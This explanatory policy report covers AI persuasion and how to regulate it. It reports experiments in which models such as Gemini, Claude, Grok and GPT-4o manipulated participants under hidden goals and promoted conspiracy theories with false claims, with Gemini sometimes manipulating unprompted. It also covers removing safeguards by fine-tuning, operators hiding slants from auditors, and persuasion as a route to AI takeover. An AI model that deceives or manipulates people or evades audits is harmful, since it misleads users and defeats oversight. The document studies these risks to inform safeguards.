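Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to a regulator, but people who do not notice that a system is influencing them have no reason to. This weakens any enforcement that relies on complaints. Automatic logs will help once the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, provided that the operator has classified its system correctly and the logs record changes to the system's instructions.

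The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can order operators to keep data and explain their systems. It supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of the largest platforms. National authorities supervise most others, such as a campaign chatbot that a small vendor builds on someone else's model.

In the United States, a company that secretly slants its assistant towards a candidate could claim that its answers are protected editorial choices. If it coordinated the slant with the campaign, the help might count as an illegal corporate contribution, but an investigator would need evidence of the coordination beyond the answers themselves.

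### What regulators have punished so far

Nearly two years after the EU's manipulation ban took effect, no fine under it appears to have become public. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the European Commission advises regulators to interpret the ban narrowly. Regulators may therefore prefer other laws when they can use them.

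Regulators have already issued fines under those laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its paid blue ticks misled people about whose identity it had verified. Neither regulator had to show that an AI had changed what someone believed.

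In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The same year, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they tested their companion chatbots and made money from them, but did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

The best-known American election case involved a much simpler technique, voice cloning. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls to thousands of voters in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to stay at home. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. If he had not disguised the calls' origin and had used a voice that didn't imitate a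 real person, the FCC could not have imposed that fine, and prosecutors could not have charged him with impersonation.

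## Can these systems be tested and restrained before release?

A regulator may never see how a system persuades people once it is talking to them in private. Testing before release could catch some problems, and safeguards could limit what the system does afterwards. In experiments, a few safeguards clearly weakened AI persuasion, but telling people that they are talking to an AI, which EU law now requires, made almost no difference.

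### Nine studies in three countries

In the manipulation experiments mentioned earlier, Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- In the explicit group, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics.
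- In the non-explicit group, Gemini also had a hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention manipulative tactics and forbade it to deceive people or invent information.
- The control group read cards that leaned towards one side.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and had what they believed was a chance to act on it with small amounts of real money. In the policy studies, they could give part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could stake an extra bonus on the investments they had just chosen. In the health studies, they could give up part of a bonus for a trial supply of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants this at the end.

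| Outcome | Slanted cards | AI, non-explicit | AI, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
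| Health: strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: gave money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

"Changed sides" covers people who started out against the message and crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Strengthened" covers people who started out neutral or in favour and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

Gemini had its largest effects in finance, the only subject in which it clearly changed what people did with money. The rise in policy donations could be due to chance, although more people were willing to sign a petition (about 40 per cent, compared with 34 per cent in the control group).

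*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, highlights that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they posed as reviews from other users. When Gemini was instructed to manipulate, a larger share of people changed sides on health than on policy. A developer who looked only at the gap between AI and cards could therefore underestimate the risk.

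Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. On health and policy, Indians were more willing to pay or take another practical step, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. But these comparisons combine all three groups, including people who only read cards, so they may show how readily people in each country sign petitions or pay money rather than where AI manipulation works best. Even so, a developer can't assume that a result from one country will hold in another.

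### What counting tactics can't predict

To measure process harm, the researchers had a language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies in the explicit group and 8.8 per cent in the non-explicit group, so Gemini sometimes manipulated people without being told to. But using these tactics more than three times as often made little difference to how many people changed sides (49 per cent against 46 per cent).

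One likely reason is that Gemini could already argue well without manipulation. Some tactics may also have backfired. People were less likely to change their minds when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear or guilt because the person was already resisting.

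The evidence that manipulation adds little is weaker than it looks. Each AI group had only about 500 people who initially opposed the message, so the true difference between the groups could range from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 10. In health, where the researchers did not count tactics, the explicit version changed the minds of 55 per cent of opponents, compared with 41 per cent for the non-explicit version.

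Automated tests can also give misleading results. The judging model was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but matched human labels only 57 per cent of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. When a language model played the participant, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5 per cent of explicit replies and 22.3 per cent of non-explicit ones, more than twice the rates with real people.

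Automated counts are still an easy way to compare how two versions of a model behave, but they don't measure how many people the model would persuade. A model trained to avoid the eight tactics could score much better and still be just as persuasive. To measure persuasion, a developer has to run trials with people, covering the subjects and countries where the system will operate.

Google has published its materials so that others can repeat the trials. So far the trials cover one model, in text only and without strong personalisation, and Google was testing its own product.

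### Labels and disclosed goals

Studies used to disagree about whether AI labels make messages less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people rated the same arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. But an argument can change people's opinions even if they rate it poorly. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after they read a message about a policy. The messages shifted opinion by 9.7 points on average, and adding an AI label changed this by only 0.1 points (plausible range −1.7 to 2.0).

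In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found the same result when they had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy.

| What participants saw | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The label gave people little new information, because at least 98 per cent of each group knew they were talking to an AI. A label could matter more where people assume they are talking to a person, as on the Reddit forum where researchers secretly ran AI accounts.

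Disclosing the chatbot's goal halved its persuasive effect. The notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its purpose, so the experiment can't show which part made people more resistant. Such notices may become less effective as people get used to them. But the experiment may also understate how well they protect people, because participants had to stay for at least two exchanges, while in real life some would read the notice and leave.

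A notice disclosing a chatbot's goals probably also weakens honest persuasion. People who saw the notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured tougher penalties for the campaign. A health service that said its chatbot was meant to get people to book a vaccination might lose some bookings, though the loss might be smaller because the chatbot would not have been told to hide its purpose. Operators could also write untruthful notices, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

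### Accuracy rules and refusals

Earlier experiments showed that AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether it could also talk people into them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model told to argue for or against it. The table shows the results when the model was told to argue for the theory.

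| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief (points out of 100) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

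Arguing against the theories worked about as well on average as arguing for them. It lowered belief by 11 to 13 points with GPT-4o and by 17 to 25 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini. It also produced very large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory, while 7 per cent moved that far towards it.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of its arguments for the theories by about 60 per cent and barely weakened its arguments against them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which it would not argue for the theory and often argued against it, lowering belief by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, its arguments had 64 per cent of their usual effect, probably because it chose suggestive facts and left out their context, which a claim-by-claim check would miss.

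An accuracy rule is likely to restrain these systems much less in ordinary politics. A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the participants' theories as false, so an honest advocate had little true evidence to use. Both sides of a dispute about taxes or immigration can usually find true evidence, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no advantage in inventing it.

Refusal training can work, but a more capable model won't necessarily refuse. Standard GPT-4o was as willing to promote conspiracy theories as the version without safeguards. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was asked to promote in 62.5 per cent of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6 per cent, while three similarly advanced models did as the researchers asked. Refusal is also less suitable where no side is plainly false, because a model that refused to argue for any candidate would block honest campaigns as well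 as dishonest ones.

Corrections helped too. After the first experiment, participants had a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, and those who had heard the case for a theory then believed it 5.8 points less than they had at the start. However, they were corrected immediately and told that the study had misled them, and few victims of a real operator would get such a correction. Because it would have been unethical to leave participants misled, we don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted without one.

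### Limits and logs

Some safeguards have not been tested directly, so the evidence for them comes from experiments with other aims. Limiting profiles and memory would probably make a system only slightly less persuasive, since personalisation adds so little. The limit would mainly help by making it harder to single out vulnerable people, as Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot did from background descriptions. But people can reveal the same facts during a conversation, so the limit can't remove this risk completely.

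More evidence supports limiting speed and length, because an AI restricted to human pace was no more persuasive than coached debaters. But shorter answers also give patients and voters less of the information they may want.

Logs let an auditor see what no single conversation shows, though they don't make a system less persuasive. In the earlier flu example, a patient would see only the false claim that the vaccine has no side effects. A log of the draft replies and their scores would show that the system had also drafted an honest reply, and that its scoring didn't penalise false claims. To be useful, the log has to include each version of the instructions and the reward, the profile data and the results of live tests. An operator could leave things out, so a copy held by another company, such as the one that hosts the model, would be more reliable. Both copies would contain very private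 conversations and need strong protection.

### An assistant that warns the target

A separate program can read the conversation and warn the target. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this on 488 people seeking advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Their program highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic and explained what hidden goal it might serve. People who saw these warnings moved 78 per cent less towards the AI's goal than people who saw no warnings.

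*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reported weaker results. Its 150 participants planned a trip and prepared for a presentation with an AI that used manipulative tactics such as flattery or favouring certain brands. Without warnings, people followed 71.7 per cent of the AI's slanted recommendations. Brief warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0 per cent, but the difference from having no warnings could be due to chance. Lessons before the conversation had no clear effect either. With only about 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

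Even the successful warnings didn't make people better at spotting manipulation. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Overall, participants flagged flattery least often, although they followed the AI's recommendations most often when it flattered them. An operator therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its system isn't manipulative.

In both trials everyone talked to a manipulative AI, so neither shows how people would react to false alarms. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 is manipulative, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. In 10,000 conversations, it would give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. People might soon ignore the warnings, or start to distrust good advice.

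### What the companies promise

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three areas and left persuasion out. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by looking for misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that the new framework split safety experts, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a category for research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, because of cybersecurity rather than persuasion.

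Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes it as covering models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but lacks the lower warning level for manipulation that it has for weapons. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what rival models can do. If a rival has already released an equally manipulative model with few safeguards, Google can conclude that its own would add little risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the document, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

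Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no threshold for persuasion in its 2024 and 2025 versions. The 2024 version explained that the risk was not yet understood well enough. The companies also have usage policies, which bind customers, and documents that describe how a model should behave.

| Company | Usage policy | Guidance on the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans political campaigning and lobbying (2025) | Allows general political arguments but not manipulation tailored to particular people or groups (2025) |
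| Google | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes meant to deceive (2024) | Asks the Gemini app for balanced answers on contested political topics |
| Anthropic | Bans deceptive political uses and voter targeting (2025) | Tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases (2026) |

OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in substance to the old one. The Model Spec's distinction between general and tailored political arguments is easy to understand but doesn't match the evidence well, because a chatbot that made the same well-informed case to everybody would keep most of its persuasive power.

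The conspiracy experiments also suggest that a company's documents are a poor guide to what its models will do. The only model that mostly refused came from OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion from its safety framework. Gemini 3 Pro came from the company with a manipulation threshold, and nearly nine in ten of its claims for the conspiracy theories were false. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always tried to promote the theory and had the largest effect of the four. All three companies have since released newer models, which would need to be tested to see whether this has changed.

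### Downloadable models and small operators

These promises cover models that a company runs on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it where the developer can't see the conversations. Further training can remove its refusals, as Dalmiere and colleagues showed with a small Llama model, and an operator needs only seconds to delete an instruction to be accurate. Further training can also remove the safeguards of a model that isn't open-weight, as it did with GPT-4o in the conspiracy experiments, but the company hosting the model can close the account of anyone it catches doing this.

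Google acknowledges in its framework that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. Even if they all did, testing the basic model would not cover what operators add later, such as a reward model.

A small operator can afford to test its own system once. The British policy study had 1,217 participants, and paying each of them £5 would cost about £6,000. But an adaptive influence system changes as it learns, and one that retrains every week would need 52 such trials a year, costing more than £300,000. A more realistic plan is to run automated checks on every version and repeat the human trial when the reward, the subject or the audience changes. This could still miss a gradual drift towards manipulation, especially if it affected only a few vulnerable people.

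Warning assistants are used by the person being targeted, so they don't need the operator's cooperation. The program that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built uses an open-weight model, which could eventually run on a person's own device without sending their conversations to another company. The program would work just as well against a persuader built on a downloaded model, if it could read the messages and recognise the tactics.

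## Should such systems be allowed to operate, and on what conditions?

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures in 2026, 16 of which became law. Proposals for persuasive systems differ mainly in what they would control. The strictest would forbid the feedback loop. Others would require a licence for certain purposes, oblige operators to put users' interests first, or rely on disclosure and liability. Free-speech groups mostly want governments to use existing laws.

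### Banning the feedback loop

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist and founder of Unanimous AI, proposes the strictest rule. In CEPA's *Worried About AI?*, he asks regulators, at a minimum, to ban AI systems from using people's real-time reactions to persuade them. A fuller version in VentureBeat's *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you* would also require systems to state their objective at the start and deny them access to personal data that could help to sway someone. His main reason is that customers can usually sense a salesperson's motives, whereas an AI can assess a customer and reveal nothing about itself. Rosenberg (2023) calls this a threat to "epistemic agency", meaning people's control over their own beliefs.

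Taken literally, the ban on adjusting to people's reactions covers too much. It would apply to a chatbot that explains why arms get sore after a flu shot when a patient mentions it, and to a tutor that tries a second explanation when the first fails. A narrower ban would let chatbots respond to what people say but forbid operators from selecting or training replies based on their effect on the target. The flu system could still offer an evening appointment to someone who works during the day, but it could no longer score draft messages by how likely they are to lead to a booking.

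The narrower ban would remove little persuasive power. In the study of nearly 77,000 people, using a reward model to choose replies added much less persuasive effect than a model had when it was only told to be persuasive. The better argument for the ban is that optimisation can teach a system to single out vulnerable people, as the simulated therapy chatbot did. As for Rosenberg's other two rules, telling people the chatbot's goal and instructions halved its effect in one experiment, but removing personal data would probably make little difference.

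Noema's *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* proposes keeping behavioural economics and neuroscience out of training data. This would be very hard, since newspapers, textbooks and novels are full of the same ideas. Models also seem to persuade mostly with information about the issue, which this filtering would leave in. A model that had never read about manipulation would also be worse at warning people about it.

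### Licences by purpose

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026), which went to a committee in May, shows what licensing might involve. Anyone operating a chatbot that "deals substantially with health information" would need a licence from the state's Department of Justice. Applicants would have to document the system's design, data practices and testing, and show proof of insurance. Once licensed, they would have to demonstrate effectiveness in peer-reviewed controlled trials, compare the chatbot with human experts, undergo an annual outside audit and report incidents every quarter. Inspectors could examine the source code and test the chatbot's replies.

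Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the operator, who has to show that a system works, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for harm before acting. But the draft's $50,000 penalty covers violations of the sections on identification and inspection and not the section that requires a licence, an omission that looks like a drafting error. The licensing part also sets aside $50,000 for publicity and nothing for inspectors, although application fees might pay for some.

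The bill also sorts chatbots by topic, so it would require a licence for a chatbot that neutrally explains prescriptions but not for one that pushes loans on lonely people. Lists of approved purposes have a similar problem. Huddleston, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out in *No, We Shouldn't Ban AI Chatbots* that an exception for education might cover Khan Academy's tutor but miss a pupil who uses a general chatbot in the same way. Huddleston also objects that officials would end up choosing which products succeed. Legislators could reduce both problems by requiring a licence only from operators who optimise a system to change what people believe or do.

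### Loyalty to the target

The same bill, Senate Bill 963, would create a duty of loyalty. A company could not design a chatbot to influence users towards results against their best interests, and it would have to be loyal to those interests when it personalises content. An earlier North Carolina licensing bill, described in Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026), would also create a duty of loyalty, and the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 301* (2026) would add one to that bill.

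The companion app that steered Ruth, the widow in the earlier example, towards a loan would probably break the duty even though her loss was small, because a court would not have to find significant harm or decide what counts as manipulation.

Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, argues for a duty of care that would require companies whose products many children use to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. That suits a companion app that endangers a teenager. A duty of loyalty would also cover an assistant that recommends the more profitable of two decent pairs of headphones, but a duty of care might not, since nobody gets hurt.

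A duty of loyalty is hard to apply where people disagree about what is good for them. A court can compare the prices of two loans, but deciding which candidate serves a voter's best interests would require it to take a political side. The bill also exempts government bodies that run chatbots for official purposes, so a government that used one to promote its policies would owe citizens no duty of loyalty.

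### Disclosure, audit and liability

Hause Lin, who led the voter experiments in three countries described earlier, proposes rules for Canadian political chatbots in *Governing AI Persuasion*. Canada's transparency rules for online political advertising apply only when someone has paid to place the message, so they don't cover a chatbot on a party's own website. Lin wants a permanent, year-round notice that names the sponsor and identifies the chatbot as AI. In the regulated periods before and during elections, campaigns would report the cost of building and running the chatbot under existing spending limits. They would also keep a written "instruction set" that lists what the chatbot may promote, which claims it may not make and when it must escalate a conversation. The election regulator could ask to see this document.

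These rules treat all parties alike and do not require an official to judge an argument. The instruction set is particularly useful because a public archive of advertisements cannot capture messages that differ for each voter.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law written for three US consumer and privacy groups, goes further. It would stop companies from using chats to choose advertisements and from profiling users' personalities beyond what is needed to answer their requests. The first rule would end the way ChatGPT and Meta now match advertisements to conversations. The bill would also make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes, even if the provider took all reasonable care.

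Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove negligence, but they must still prove that the chatbot caused the injury, which is difficult. The rule would therefore help someone with a serious and traceable injury much more than it would help a million people who each bought a slightly unsuitable product.

Other proposals would help people and researchers see what a system is doing. Rahman and colleagues found that noticing personalisation did not protect people from it, so they want users to be able to inspect, correct or remove the personal information behind a response before the persuasion begins. CETEP's *Democracy in AI Mediated Environments* (2026) recommends giving researchers better access to platforms. It also recommends widening the EU's definitions of manipulation and systemic risk to include the harm that synthetic content does to information environments.

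### Relying on existing law

*Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that laws against fraud, defamation and election interference already apply to people who use AI. FIRE objects to compulsory AI labels because they force people to carry a government message. It also expects vague rules to make developers suppress lawful answers. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) opposes bans on companion chatbots for children, arguing that such bans would require intrusive age checks and often cover general chatbots as well. ITIF prefers better parental controls.

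FIRE is right that a label saying only "this is AI" has drawbacks and, on current evidence, protects almost nobody. But existing law usually applies after someone has discovered a wrong, and victims of hidden persuasion may never discover it.

### Does weak field evidence justify waiting?

Sceptics have good evidence that generative AI has not had the large effects on elections that people predicted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* concludes that these effects did not happen in 2024, and Tadepalli found no sign of them in 2026. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries more that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations will erode trust in them. Campaigns may also have their own reasons for restraint. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that large-scale automated persuasion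 depends on whether people accept it, engage with it and keep trusting the organisations that use it.

However, most of this evidence concerns campaigns that struggle to get voters' attention. A shopping assistant already has the customer's attention. In the e-book experiment, an openly persuasive assistant led most people to choose a sponsored book.

Waiting won't necessarily produce better evidence. Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot service to run their field experiment. They recommend that future research measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, which outsiders can't easily do while the conversations stay on companies' servers. Requiring operators to keep logs and give researchers access to them would supply some of the facts the sceptics want to wait for.

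Rules also tend to be easier to introduce before an industry depends on the practices they restrict. In RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, Matt Freear draws this lesson from social media, which governments regulated late and badly. ChatGPT's advertising grew into a large business within months, and a business of that size will fight rules that would have cost it little at the start. Chatbot use is growing in politics too. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that nearly 5 per cent of UK voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections in May 2026.

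There is a strong case for acting early to require logging, disclosure of goals and access for researchers. If the danger turns out to be small, these rules will have required some storage and paperwork and added some risk to privacy. The case for early broad bans is much weaker, because if they prove unnecessary, people will have gone without useful services for years.

### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

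Fortune (2023) describes a hypothetical US presidential election in which the Republicans use a persuasion machine called Clogger and the Democrats respond with one called Dogger. The party with the more effective machine wins, and nobody really knows why it won.

Reach could matter more than persuasiveness. Suppose one campaign's chatbot talks to 300,000 people and its rival's talks to 100,000, and each wins over 1 per cent of them. The first campaign gains 3,000 votes and the second 1,000. If the second campaign's chatbot were twice as persuasive, that campaign would gain 2,000 votes, still 1,000 fewer than its rival. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that exposure to digital content generally varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

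The same paper describes a second way power could become concentrated. Even if both sides can use the best models, the companies that build them can decide which positions the models will produce arguments for. On the other hand, cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents, and probably would when both sides have to find their own audience. But a charity with an excellent chatbot still can't match the reach of a company that owns a popular assistant.

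Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to ask what political elites would do if persuasion became cheaper. An elite that gains H from getting its policy through will pay to move public support by at most Δ, where the cost of that shift equals H. If moving support by x costs kx², then:

Δ = √(H ÷ k)

If AI cuts the cost of persuasion (k) by three-quarters, the largest shift in support that the elite will pay for (Δ) doubles, for instance from 5 to 10 percentage points. The elite will then pay to raise support for a policy from 42 per cent to the 50 per cent it needs, which it would not have done before.

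In Kunievsky's model, a single elite that might change its mind later prefers a public split close to 50–50, because a divided public is easy to tip either way. When two rival elites take turns in power, each also has a reason to push opinion so far towards its own side that it is too hard for the other to reverse. The rivals' efforts therefore need not cancel out, and competition can entrench opinions or divide people further.

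The model assumes that opinions stay where an elite has put them. But in the contest with expert persuaders, most of AI's effect on opinion had worn off when the researchers checked months later. If the effects of real campaigns faded in the same way, campaigns would have to keep paying to maintain them. That would make entrenchment more expensive and give an even larger advantage to whoever has the most money or the most regular contact with voters.

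### Would a ban leave only the covert operators?

A ban on the whole technology would do little to stop a foreign agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, while a health service would obey it and switch off its vaccination adviser. This is a good objection to a total ban, but it is less convincing against a ban on particular practices by large companies, which have offices, bank accounts and employees who might report them. Those companies also have an audience that comes back every day, which covert operators usually lack.

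Velez and colleagues add that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could send the chatbot the same prompts over time and look for changes. If a chatbot raised its hidden topic in 3.4 per cent of conversations, as theirs did, an auditor would need about 135 similar conversations for a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.966¹³⁵ ≈ 0.99).

Proving a slant would take many more, because a chatbot with no hidden instruction sometimes mentions the subject too. The auditor would also have to know what to look for and use accounts with realistic histories, since the hidden instruction depended on what each user already believed. A company that recognised the auditor's accounts could hide the slant from them. Outside audits are therefore a useful check, but they can't replace access to the instructions.

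### What is lost if useful systems are withheld?

The loss from withholding a persuasion system should be measured against the best simple alternative. If the HPV chatbot's effect in the Chinese trial held for 100,000 similar families, withholding it would mean 5,300 fewer bookings or vaccinations. But in the other HPV trial, a government leaflet did at least as well as the chatbots, so the loss might be close to zero where good leaflets are available. The loss is larger where there is no alternative, as in a health service with no diabetes coaches to hire.

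In *Using AI?*, Shapira imagines the World Health Organization "translating" one message about disease prevention into a different argument for each person, and thinks this could save millions of lives. The evidence that tailoring works is too weak to support that claim.

Most of the useful systems in these trials were not optimised on people's reactions, so a narrow ban would not affect them. But it would cover the program that learned which reminders got each diabetes patient to take their pills, so it would need an exception for patients who have asked for that kind of help.

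Companion chatbots are a harder case. Huddleston cites 30 Replika users who said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. Such reports are a reason not to shut down a service overnight without offering its users an alternative, though they don't show how many people the app helps or harms overall.

### How much should superhuman persuasion count?

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) thinks AI could soon be far more persuasive than the best humans. Linch expects this to be important in many of the most likely ways that AI could take control from people. Even without a takeover, AI persuasion could spread false beliefs when people most need sound judgement, or lock in preferences that people would have rejected after more thought. Linch rates current systems below a typical professional persuader, so these concerns are a reason to prepare for future systems.

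Very large harms can dominate a calculation even when they are unlikely, and because nobody knows how unlikely they are, the calculation could justify almost any rule. Logging that cost £10 million a year, for example, would be worth it on average if it cut the yearly chance of a £100 billion disaster by just 1 in 10,000. It is more useful to ask whether a given rule would reduce the danger. Closing a vaccination chatbot would not reduce it, because the ability to persuade comes largely from general models that would exist anyway. The danger might be reduced by testing how persuasive each new model is and requiring fresh approval when an operator adopts it.

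An official deciding whether to shut down an extremely persuasive system may be getting advice from that system or from people it has already convinced. Before launch, the regulator should therefore set numerical conditions for shutting it down.

### An approval procedure

A workable procedure could combine parts of these proposals. It would apply when an operator optimises a system to change what people believe or do, or accepts payment to have it promote something in conversation. Small trials could go ahead under ordinary research ethics rules.

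1. **Approval.** A regulator independent of the operator decides. A health service should not approve its own adviser. For political systems, the election authority should only register them and check that the paperwork is complete, because a power to refuse would let the government silence its opponents.
2. **Evidence.** The operator supplies the system's goal, reward, instructions and data sources, its answers to the six questions about manipulation set out earlier, and a trial against the best simple alternative.
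3. **Staged release.** The system goes first to 1,000 people, then to 20,000 and then to 200,000.
4. **Comparison group.** Five per cent of people keep getting the simple alternative.
5. **Harm thresholds.** The operator and regulator agree in advance which results will pause the system.
6. **Logs.** An independent auditor can read the conversations, rejected drafts and every version of the instructions.
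7. **Power to stop.** The regulator can order the operator to switch to a plain version within a day, so that people don't lose the service altogether.

The stages matter because small trials miss rare harms. If none of n people in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at 95 per cent confidence. A trial of 1,000 people with no cases therefore leaves open a rate of up to about 3,000 per million users. With 20,000 people and no cases, that upper limit falls to 150 per million, and with 200,000 it falls to 15.

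The auditor should read a larger share of vulnerable users' conversations, because the first stage will include few of these users. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, that stage includes only about 20 of them, and finding no harm among 20 people can't rule out harm to 14 per cent of the group.

The comparison group at the last stage has 10,000 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.3 percentage points if about 30 per cent of people book a vaccination. A new reward, audience or underlying model would send the system back to the second stage. This would slow down operators who want to retrain every week, which is partly the intention.

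### Four cases

| | Vaccination adviser | School tutor | Campaign texter | Shopping assistant paid by sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Health regulator | Education authority | Election authority (registration only) | Consumer regulator |
| Main evidence | More vaccinations than a good leaflet achieves | Better scores weeks later, without AI | Sponsor, costs, data and instructions | Choices as good as with a neutral assistant |
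| Comparison group | Patients who get the leaflet | Classes without the motivational messages | Voters who get ordinary texts (voluntary) | Customers of a neutral assistant |
| Reason to stop | It hides medical warnings | Use rises but learning doesn't | It keeps texting after a refusal | Customers pay more for worse products |
| Result | Staged release | Pilot in lessons | Allowed, with sponsor and goal shown | Labelled advertisements allowed, paid persuasion refused |

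The policy positions would decide the same cases differently.

| Position | Vaccination adviser | School tutor | Campaign texter | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on real-time optimisation | Only without a reward for bookings | Only if it adapts to teach, not to persuade | Only with fixed tactics | Only with fixed tactics |
| Licence by purpose | Yes, after trials | Yes, after trials | No workable test | Probably no |
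| Duty of loyalty | Yes | Yes | No workable test | No |
| Disclosure, audit and liability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if payments are visible |
| Existing law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it deceives |

The positions differ least over the vaccination adviser. Only the ban would require the health service to remove the reward for bookings. A trial could compare the adviser with and without that reward to measure what would be lost.

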